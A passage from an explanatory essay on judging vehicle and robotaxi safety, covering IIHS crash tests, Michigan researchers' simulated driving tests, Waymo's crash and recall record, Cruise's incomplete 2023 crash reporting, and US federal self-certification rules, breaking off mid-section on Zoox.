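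Engineers could see a difference between the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue once they removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester looked symmetrical but would still have earned only a marginal rating. Subaru had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side, which even a mechanic might not notice.

IIHS had encouraged the makers to improve the driver's side first if that let them fix more models quickly, so they were not simply cheating. The changes made drivers safer, but passengers could easily have assumed that the good rating applied to them too.

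IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V in the older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, and both did well. Makers sell many models worldwide, and in countries where the driver sits on the right, other organisations run this test on the right side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no such reason to strengthen both sides for that test.

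IIHS soon began rating the passenger's side. In the first group, 10 of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings, according to *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. By 2023, nearly every vehicle earned good ratings on both sides.

Back-seat safety took much longer to improve. IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs* (2023) reports that in vehicles from 2007 onwards, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. This was because makers had improved belts and airbags mainly in the front, where testers put their dummies, not because the back seat had become more dangerous. IIHS added a dummy behind the driver in 2022, and now requires a good rating in that test for either of its safety awards. IIHS (2026) reports that 63 vehicles had earned awards by March, up from 48 a year earlier, despite the tougher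 rules.

Ratings can also help bystanders, whom the market for batteries in New York did little to protect. The higher of the two IIHS awards now requires a good rating for automatic braking to avoid hitting pedestrians. Few buyers would pay much for that feature alone, but a maker that wants to advertise the award has to provide it. This works because the maker is a known company with a brand to protect, and because IIHS can test any model it can buy.

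### Why crash tests say little about a driverless car

A crash test starts after the driving has already gone wrong. Newer tests of automatic braking start a few seconds earlier, but they still follow a set procedure. The car approaches a dummy car, motorcycle or lorry at 31, 37 or 43 mph, and engineers record whether it slows down in time. These tests leave out most of what a driver does, such as choosing a gap at a roundabout or noticing that another driver is about to run a red light. This hardly matters for ordinary cars, because the state tests drivers separately.

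In a robotaxi, the driver is part of the product. A robotaxi with an excellent body and faultless brakes can still be dangerous if it lingers in another car's blind spot or stops so abruptly that the car behind hits it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call this aspect of safety *behavioural safety*. They add that software based on machine learning may respond differently each time, so passing a scripted test once proves less than it would for a steel beam.

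One alternative is to wait for the cars' crash record and judge them by it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work for an institute best known for crash tests, judged Waymo's robotaxis this way in *Rise of the machines* (2026). But a record exists only after the cars have driven millions of miles among people who never agreed to the experiment. Liu and his colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, want outside testers to examine the driving before a company deploys large numbers of cars. Their proposal, published in October 2026, has two parts.

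### The Behavioral Competency Test

This part resembles the road test for a driving licence. The tester picks a skill that every driver needs and tests it many times at different levels of difficulty. This is a *black box* test, meaning the tester watches what the car does without needing to know how its software works.

One of the skills is coping with a car that cuts in from the next lane. Each case is a combination of two numbers, the gap between the cars when the other one starts to move over and the difference in their speeds. The researchers used 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic to see which combinations occur and how hard human drivers brake. They then sorted the possible cases by the braking needed to avoid a collision. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99% of the human responses. They left out cases that need almost no braking and those in which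 no human driver could have avoided a collision.

For this skill they chose 36 cases, with more at the dangerous end, and ran each case three times. The car fails if it has a collision in any run.

Liu and colleagues say that a car which passes has the skill at a confidence level of 95%. That figure depends on the assumption that a car which handles one case will also handle similar ones. If the tester had drawn 36 cut-ins at random, a perfect score would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1 in 12, by the same arithmetic as for product reviews. Choosing hard cases and spreading them out makes the test more informative than a random draw. But software can fail in a narrow range of conditions between two cases it handles well, so the assumption about similar cases is less safe for a computer than for a person.

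### The Driving Intelligence Test

The other part estimates how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. The researchers used a computer to simulate human drivers on a small road network with traffic lights and roundabouts. At any moment, each driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a missed red light.

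Human drivers crash only about three times per million miles in the Michigan data the researchers used, so a simulation with realistic traffic would consist almost entirely of uneventful driving. Testers can avoid this with *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events much more common than they really are and then gives each resulting crash correspondingly less weight.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that the software being tested crashes in one such cut-in out of ten. Its true rate is one crash per million miles. The tester now makes dangerous cut-ins 1,000 times more common and counts each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash:

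| In 100,000 simulated miles | Realistic traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-ins | 1 | 1,000 |
| Crashes, on average | 0.1 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Weighted crashes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both columns give the right answer on average, but a tester using realistic traffic would usually see no crash and learn almost nothing. An estimate based on 100 crashes should be within about 20% of the truth, but getting that many from realistic traffic would take 100 million miles.

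In general, let P(x) be the probability that a particular sequence of traffic events x occurs in the realistic simulation, and q(x) its probability in the altered one. After n laps, the estimated chance of a crash per lap is

(1/n) × the sum, over all laps that ended in a crash, of P(x)/q(x).

If the tester makes each of two separate mistakes 1,000 times more likely, and the car crashes on a lap where both occur, that crash counts as one-millionth of a crash.

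The program also chooses which events to make more common. At each moment, it multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre that every nearby car might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes the most threatening car more likely to do something dangerous, while the others behave as usual. It estimates the chance of a crash as if the car under test reacted roughly as a human would.

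This may be a weakness, because software may fail where a human would not. Importance sampling still gives the right estimate on average, as long as the altered traffic leaves every realistic event possible. But the program won't make those failures more common, so the test may miss them. If one occurs in 1 lap out of 10,000, a test of 3,500 laps has about a 70% chance of missing it.

### What happened when the researchers tried it

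In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system that researchers often use. It passed 6 of the 14 skills, including following another car, stopping at red lights and giving way to people on a crossing. It failed the other eight, some of them badly:

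| Skill | Cases that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crossing | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 71% |
| Another car turning left across its path | 56% |
| Another car entering a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

It drove about 3,500 laps in the simulated traffic and crashed at an estimated rate of once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

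The laps also revealed faults that no one had written a scenario for. In one small roundabout, the software tried to steer around a car that was edging in and then got stuck, but only if the two cars were in particular positions. The researchers told the developers, who fixed the fault. The software also kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to stop. At one junction, it stopped on a green light for a car facing a red one, because it predicted other cars' movements without taking the traffic lights into account.

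Liu and colleagues then took a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software to a test track. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms, which a car can drive over without damage. The Tesla passed all ten cases. This showed that outsiders can test a commercial car without its maker's help. It showed very little about how safe the car is, because ten passes rule out only failure rates above about one in four.

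### How much a simulated crash rate can prove

The researchers gave Autoware the exact position of every car and pedestrian instead of making it find them with cameras and other sensors, so the test left out every crash that begins with the software failing to detect something. They acknowledge this and suggest adding simulated sensor images in future.

The simulated drivers may also be unrealistic. The researchers adjusted the drivers' mistakes to reproduce the real pattern of crashes, so it is partly expected that their crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, is very close to the real rate of 3.00. The match also does not show that the simulated drivers would react to a robotaxi as real ones do. Some people may cut in front of a robotaxi more readily because they expect it to brake.

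Such errors could not account for a crash rate 1,000 times the human one, but they would matter much more for a good commercial system. If a robotaxi really crashes half as often as a human driver, a simulation that is wrong by a factor of three could make it look more dangerous than a human driver. The test is therefore better at identifying unsafe systems than at ranking safe ones, at least until someone compares its estimates with the records of robotaxis on real roads. Kahane made this kind of comparison for crash tests fifteen years after NCAP began.

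A car's frame stays much the same after IIHS has tested it, but a robotaxi company may replace its software every few weeks. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in an older essay, *Regulating Robocar Safety*, that outside certifiers would find it "close to impossible" to re-certify each new version by their own procedures. This objection is strong for track tests but weaker for simulation. The 3,500 laps took about 936 hours of computing, but each lap is separate, so a tester with more servers could finish sooner. Templeton expects companies to run each new version through huge simulations overnight. An outside tester could do the same only with access to every version.

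Makers could also tune their software to the test. The set scenarios are the most vulnerable, as the small overlap test was when IIHS crashed only one side of the car. Varying the traffic randomly on every lap helps, because a company cannot memorise it. But the team's simulator is open-source, so a company could train its software against the same simulated drivers and have it learn their habits instead of real drivers' habits.

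Tuning a car to pass a test can be useful, as it was when cars grew stronger after 2012. It helps if the changes that make the car pass also work on the road. A thicker pillar probably does, since it resists a tree much as it resists a barrier. A driving program that has learned exactly when simulated drivers give way may be less reliable at a real junction. Testers could keep some traffic models secret and replace them regularly, as examiners do with exam questions.

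Finally, a company might refuse to take part. IIHS does not need Toyota's consent to crash a RAV4, and the Michigan team could test a Tesla because Tesla sells its cars. But most robotaxi companies do not sell their cars, and the simulated test needs a working copy of the software. A company confident of its product might volunteer to reassure passengers. One that expects a bad result can decline, or can run the public version of the test privately and publish only the results it likes, much as banks did with ratings of their mortgage securities. Cities or insurers could reduce this problem by dealing only with companies that let an outside tester run the test and publish every result.

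### UL 4600 and the written safety case

Underwriters Laboratories took a different approach in UL 4600, a 2020 standard for assessing a maker's *safety case*. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. A maker might claim that its car will not hit a cyclist at night, break this down into claims about the sensors, the software and the braking distance, and cite test results for each. The assessor looks for gaps in the argument and for claims without enough evidence.

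A safety case can cover things that no driving test would reveal, such as who cleans the sensors and what the car does if a computer fails on a motorway. It can also describe how the company checks software updates, and commit the company to repeating certain tests before each release. This partly answers Templeton's objection, because the assessor judges the company's procedure instead of each version.

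But the assessor depends on what the company has written, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's documents about MCAS. If a company mistakenly believes its software gives way at roundabouts, it will say so in its safety case, and the assessor may be convinced. The Michigan tester doesn't rely on the company's account and would see the car collide during the test.

Liu and colleagues criticise UL 4600 and similar standards for concentrating on the vehicle's own systems instead of its behaviour in traffic. Their criticism seems to apply more to relying on a safety case alone than to using one, since a company can include the results of an outside driving test as evidence. An assessor could require those results for the most important claims, and the tester could use the safety case to decide what to try next. For example, if the company claims that its car always notices a child stepping out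 from behind a van, the tester can check this with a child-sized dummy.

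## Robotaxi crash records: what Waymo published and what Cruise left out

Judging robotaxis by their crashes takes a great many miles of driving, because even human drivers rarely kill anyone. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock calculated how many in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for product reviews, a robotaxi fleet must drive about three times that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no more deadly. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the distance as 275 million miles.

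A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. In 2016 no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles.

A clean record of that length would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went into service.

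### Deaths in crashes involving a Waymo

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has covered about that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total six months earlier was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million miles in July.

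Whether Waymo has passed RAND's test depends on which deaths count. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* describes two fatal crashes. In one, a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, and a third vehicle then killed him. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August, when a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

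No Waymo seems to have caused any of these deaths. But RAND's rate includes every road death, whoever was to blame, so it would be unfair to excuse Waymo from crashes that other people caused without excusing human drivers too. If the two earlier deaths count in full, Waymo had two by June, when the national rate predicts about three. A fleet no safer than average would do that well 43% of the time. Each death also lengthens the distance the test requires:

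| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

AGI Friday prefers to divide each death equally among the vehicles involved. This is closer to how the national rate works, since that rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. By this method, Waymo's share of the two earlier deaths is less than one. That is encouraging, but there is too little data for a firm conclusion. The national rate also isn't an ideal comparison, because it includes rural roads where robotaxis do not go.

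Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw separate conclusions about deaths. It cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in a simulated car. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about speeding and drunk driving, which the software avoids by design, but a company's simulation of its own product can leave out mistakes the company has not thought of.

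RAND's calculation also assumes that the cars and the way people use them stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an email in which the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini stresses this assumption. Waymo changes its software often, and it has added new cities, new vehicles and, for a time, freeways. A hundred million safe miles on last year's software are reassuring about the company's methods, but they do not rule out a new fault in this year's software.

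### What Waymo's injury figures show

Injuries give better statistics than deaths because they are much more common. Testimony by RAND gives 78 injuries per 100 million miles in 2015, about 70 times the number of deaths. Waymo compares its crashes with how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply the counts below. The intervals treat the human rate as exactly known and Waymo's crashes as independent.

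| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| A pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer | 85% to 97% |

These counts include every crash, regardless of who caused it. The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these made up almost half of its total. A careful driver can avoid pulling out in front of someone but can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

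The figure for serious injuries is the most striking but also the least certain. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two of the unknown cases were serious, the count would rise from three to five and the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where the cars operate, and with official estimates of how many miles people drive there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they divide the number of crashed vehicles by the number of miles.

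Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers should count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi fleet's rate is like each driver's rate, because the fleet's mileage does not include the other driver's. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the crash figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

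Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, and Waymo's customers mostly travel in busy districts. When calculating the human crash rate, the researchers therefore weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's mileage. The result depends heavily on this adjustment. Waymo's own rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate it uses for comparison ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference in human rates is the main reason the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

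Robotaxi companies must report much smaller collisions than most drivers would report to the police. Waymo accounts for this by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. That assumption raises the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes in its airbag or serious injury comparisons, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

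Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so some of their advantage might come from better brakes and bodywork. They also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The airbag figures help account for empty trips, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and deployments fell by as much as injuries did.

None of these biases seems large enough to reverse the result. The estimated human injury rate would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no safer than the average human driver. But the biases do affect how precisely anyone should state the benefit. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is a central estimate of crashes avoided, not a minimum, and it would be about 513 without the correction for unreported crashes.

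### Checks by people outside the company

The most independent check comes from Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), who used federal crash reports, state police records and official mileage estimates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

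In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed, case by case, the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that human drivers had caused the overwhelming majority. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need to estimate mileage. It can't show how often robotaxis crash, but its results are consistent with Waymo's, since crashes at junctions make up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

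These checks are not fully independent, because they all use crash reports that Waymo files. An analyst could find a mistake in Waymo's arithmetic but could not detect a crash that Waymo had failed to report. Insurance claims are a separate source, because they come from people who believe a Waymo damaged their car or injured them and who have a strong reason to report it.

The reinsurer Swiss Re studied liability claims with Waymo's researchers. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of 2018 to 2021 model-year cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Those figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars overall, so vehicle age explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims also reflect fault, which crash counts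 don't measure. Waymo's staff helped with the study but did not control who filed a claim.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was unconvinced in January that they are, and added that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if they prove safer. We still don't know whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The institute's July study makes the same doubt hard to defend for injuries on city streets, but only for Waymo and the sort of roads it uses. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

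### School buses and closed freeways

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still do something dangerous that hardly any human driver would do. In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. Neither the features nor the change was foolish by itself, but together they caused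 the fault, as some of the changes to the 737 MAX did.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected what the company later identified as the first case. Police issued 12 citations for the same behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that a video from Atlanta prompted the first federal inquiry, in October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and all the affected cars had new software by 17 November.

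The problem continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing the street, and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the new software had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. None of the incidents described in the recall report led to a collision, so the table of injuries does not include them.

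NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a Waymo driving past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

Elliot Slade was in one of them with his fiancée. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him saying that the car accelerated to 70 mph towards what looked like trucks and police, and that "for the first time, we felt completely helpless". Nobody answered his calls for help. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped, and Waymo offered the couple three free rides worth up to $40 each.

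Waymo stopped using freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It owns all of them, so no customer had to bring in a car, and the recall meant changing the software. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to an updated NHTSA filing. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

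Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have given much warning of this. The incidents also cast doubt on an assumption behind the confidence intervals, that crashes are independent. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next usually does not, but seven Waymos misread similar closures on one day because they were running the same software. A fleet can therefore go a long time without a serious accident and then have several at once, and a calculation that assumes independence will understate that danger.

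### Who noticed each fault

| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Who noticed, as far as the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting stationary barriers | 1,212 in May 2025 | NHTSA cited at least seven incidents before the recall |
| Driving on past school buses | 3,067 in December 2025 | Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case; police, schools and a video from Atlanta showed that it was recurring |
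| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 in May 2026 | Probably Waymo, because the car was empty |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 in June 2026 | Waymo's safety committee reviewed the first cases; riders later experienced it |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, and moving off despite police hand signals | 4,488 in each of two recalls in November 2026 | State officials acted on the lane closures; another driver filmed a Waymo passing police |

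The first row comes from *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, and the flood recall comes from Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the last case, in which a motorist recorded a Waymo trying to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

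Waymo probably saw most of these faults early, since every car records what it does. Outsiders noticed when a fault came back after the company had fixed it, and they made it harder to treat the fault as minor. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison is reasonable for estimating total risk, but a school district counting violations from its buses doesn't have to accept it.

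Riders were often not in a position to notice a car's mistakes. Many of the cars were empty, and although a passenger can tell that a car has entered a construction zone at 70 mph, one looking at a phone may not see a bus's stop sign. Non-customers such as other drivers, police officers and bus operators were often better placed to notice these mistakes.

### What companies have to report

Outside analysts can study robotaxi crashes because of a 2021 federal order from NHTSA. It requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and NHTSA publishes the reports. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list linking its crash counts to the federal ones, so that other researchers can repeat its calculations.

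NHTSA relaxed the order on 16 June 2025, according to Waymo (2025). Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and need not report minor ones that cause less than $1,000 of damage. They must still report crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, so the change should hardly affect Waymo's main comparisons. But a drop in reported minor crashes after June 2025 would not by itself show that the cars have improved. For a few months the public reports also lacked postcodes, which made it harder to compare a crash with others in the same area. NHTSA restored them that September.

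The order covers only crashes. In March 2026, a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A delay like that can lead to a death without a collision, and it would not appear in the crash data.

### What Cruise left out

All of this depends on companies telling the truth. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main competitor in 2023. It advertised that its cars crashed less often than human drivers.

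On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. The robotaxi was programmed to pull over and clear the road after that kind of crash, so it started moving and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver who first hit her fled.

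A human driver might well have hit the woman too, but most would have known she was under the car. The dragging was therefore the most informative part of the event for judging the robotaxi, and Cruise failed to explain it.

Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording, but that poor internet connections had probably prevented officials in some meetings from seeing it properly. The staff had decided to rely on the video to show what happened and did not mention the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The company also left the dragging out of its account to journalists and its first crash report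 to NHTSA.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The two agencies discovered this by comparing what Cruise had told them, without needing to understand the software.

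Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive them. The courts and agencies were less forgiving:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million, for incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

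These add up to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a business that General Motors had put more than $10 billion into. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in December 2024. California had this power over Cruise only because it required a permit.

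The woman was a bystander, so customers who studied the two companies' records and chose Waymo did not protect her from Cruise's cars. If Cruise had lost business because of the crash, that would have helped only later pedestrians, and only if customers had learned what happened, which they could not have done from a report that omitted it.

Nothing suggests that Waymo has hidden injuries. Its cars have driven far more miles than Cruise's did, and insurance claims support its figures. But the Cruise case shows why it matters that a regulator can demand the original recording, since a company's published totals may be wrong if it has described a crash inaccurately.

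### Trusting the numbers or trusting the design

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, interviewed 50 people who develop or research self-driving cars. In *How can we know a self-driving car is safe?* (2021), he found that they talked about safety in two main ways.

Some offered what he calls safety in numbers. They judged a car's safety by its performance, and hoped figures such as miles driven or crashes avoided would reassure the public. Others spoke of safety by design. They thought the technology was inherently hard to make safe, and wanted to know why a system behaved as it did and how its makers had tested it.

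The school bus fault shows what the second group is worried about. It barely shows up in the crash figures, because no child was hurt. An engineer who examined the design would ask why a change to the software's predictions could cancel a stop for a school bus, and whether the company had tested for that before the release. The answers would be worrying even if every crash rate had improved.

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash record because anyone can download the counts, but most of the evidence behind its safety case is inside the company. Waymo relies on both, and says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish that the cars are safe enough to release. A city could reasonably ask for the crash record, to find out whether the company's methods have worked so far, and the design evidence, to judge whether they will work on the next release. The Michigan researchers' simulated driving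 test would help with that judgment.

Stilgoe also held workshops with members of the public, who asked what the cars were for, a question that neither group of engineers had made central. Asking whether a car is safe enough leads to asking what it is safe enough for, and for whom. A passenger getting home from a bar has a reason to accept some risk, but a person living beside the route does not have that reason.

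### Does riding in one change people's minds?

The record so far has not persuaded most people. In the 2026 University of Southern California survey described earlier, most Los Angeles County residents doubted that driverless rides were safe, although Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles there. The motoring organisation AAA found in early 2025 that 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, up from 9% a year before, while about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

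The market research firm J.D. Power found in 2025 that robotaxi riders were far more confident in self-driving vehicles than people who had never tried one. Companies like to cite such results as proof that riding in one makes people more confident.

Riding in a robotaxi may make people trust the cars more, but people who already trust them are also more likely to ride. If 300 of a town's 1,000 residents trust robotaxis and half of those take a ride, while only 5% of the 700 doubters do, then 81% of riders and only 18% of non-riders will trust the cars, even if no ride has changed anybody's mind. A researcher could measure the effect of riding by offering free rides to people chosen at random and comparing their later opinions with those of people who did not get the offer.

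A ride can also reduce trust. Slade told a television station that he was unsure whether he would use his free trips. His experience was real evidence of a fault, whereas a smooth ride is only weak evidence of safety. People won over by smooth rides may be right about Waymo's cars, but they would have felt much the same after a smooth ride with Cruise.

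## Zoox, Tesla and British law: permission first or the maker's own word

Nobody in the federal government tested how well Waymo's or Cruise's cars drove before they carried passengers, because American law doesn't require it. Cars are self-certified, as sticking plasters are in Europe, so a company can put them on the road on the strength of its own declaration. Britain has decided that driverless cars need official permission first. In 2026 two American companies with very similar vehicles differed in the same way, as Zoox asked for permission and Tesla relied on its own declaration.

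### What American standards cover

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards each cover one part of a car, such as its brakes, lights, mirrors or airbags. The maker runs whatever tests it thinks necessary and then certifies that the car complies. NHTSA can test cars already on sale, demand the maker's evidence and order a recall.

Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes, because stopping distance hardly depends on who measures it. Anyone with a car and a test track could show that a maker had certified bad brakes.

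None of the federal standards tests how a car behaves in traffic, because regulators assumed that a licensed human would be driving. A company that installs its software in a car with ordinary controls, as Waymo does, can meet them all without showing anyone that the software stops at red lights.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA is working on rules for how driverless cars drive, and that its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. In July 2026 the agency planned to start by asking the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car needs and how to measure them. It might adopt something like the Michigan researchers' test of separate driving skills, published three months later. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red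 Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that will gather data for the new standards. Counted from July 2026, that research will end in July 2029, after Morrison's target date, so he will have to write the rules before it ends or miss the target.

NHTSA is moving faster to remove requirements that make sense only for a human driver. By July it had proposed changes to the standards for brakes, gear selection, windscreen clearing and tyre labels, and had announced plans to change those for mirrors, lights, controls and several other parts. In September it hoped to finish "in the coming months" and stressed that the existing standards applied until then. Cars without mirrors or pedals may therefore become fully legal a couple of years before any federal rule sets a standard for how well they must drive.

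### Zoox asks for an exemption

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a box-shaped robotaxi with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox itself certified the vehicle in 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation, and its December 2024 inspection report listed several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). Zoox said it had acted in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It acknowledged NHTSA's view that even a driverless car needed hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

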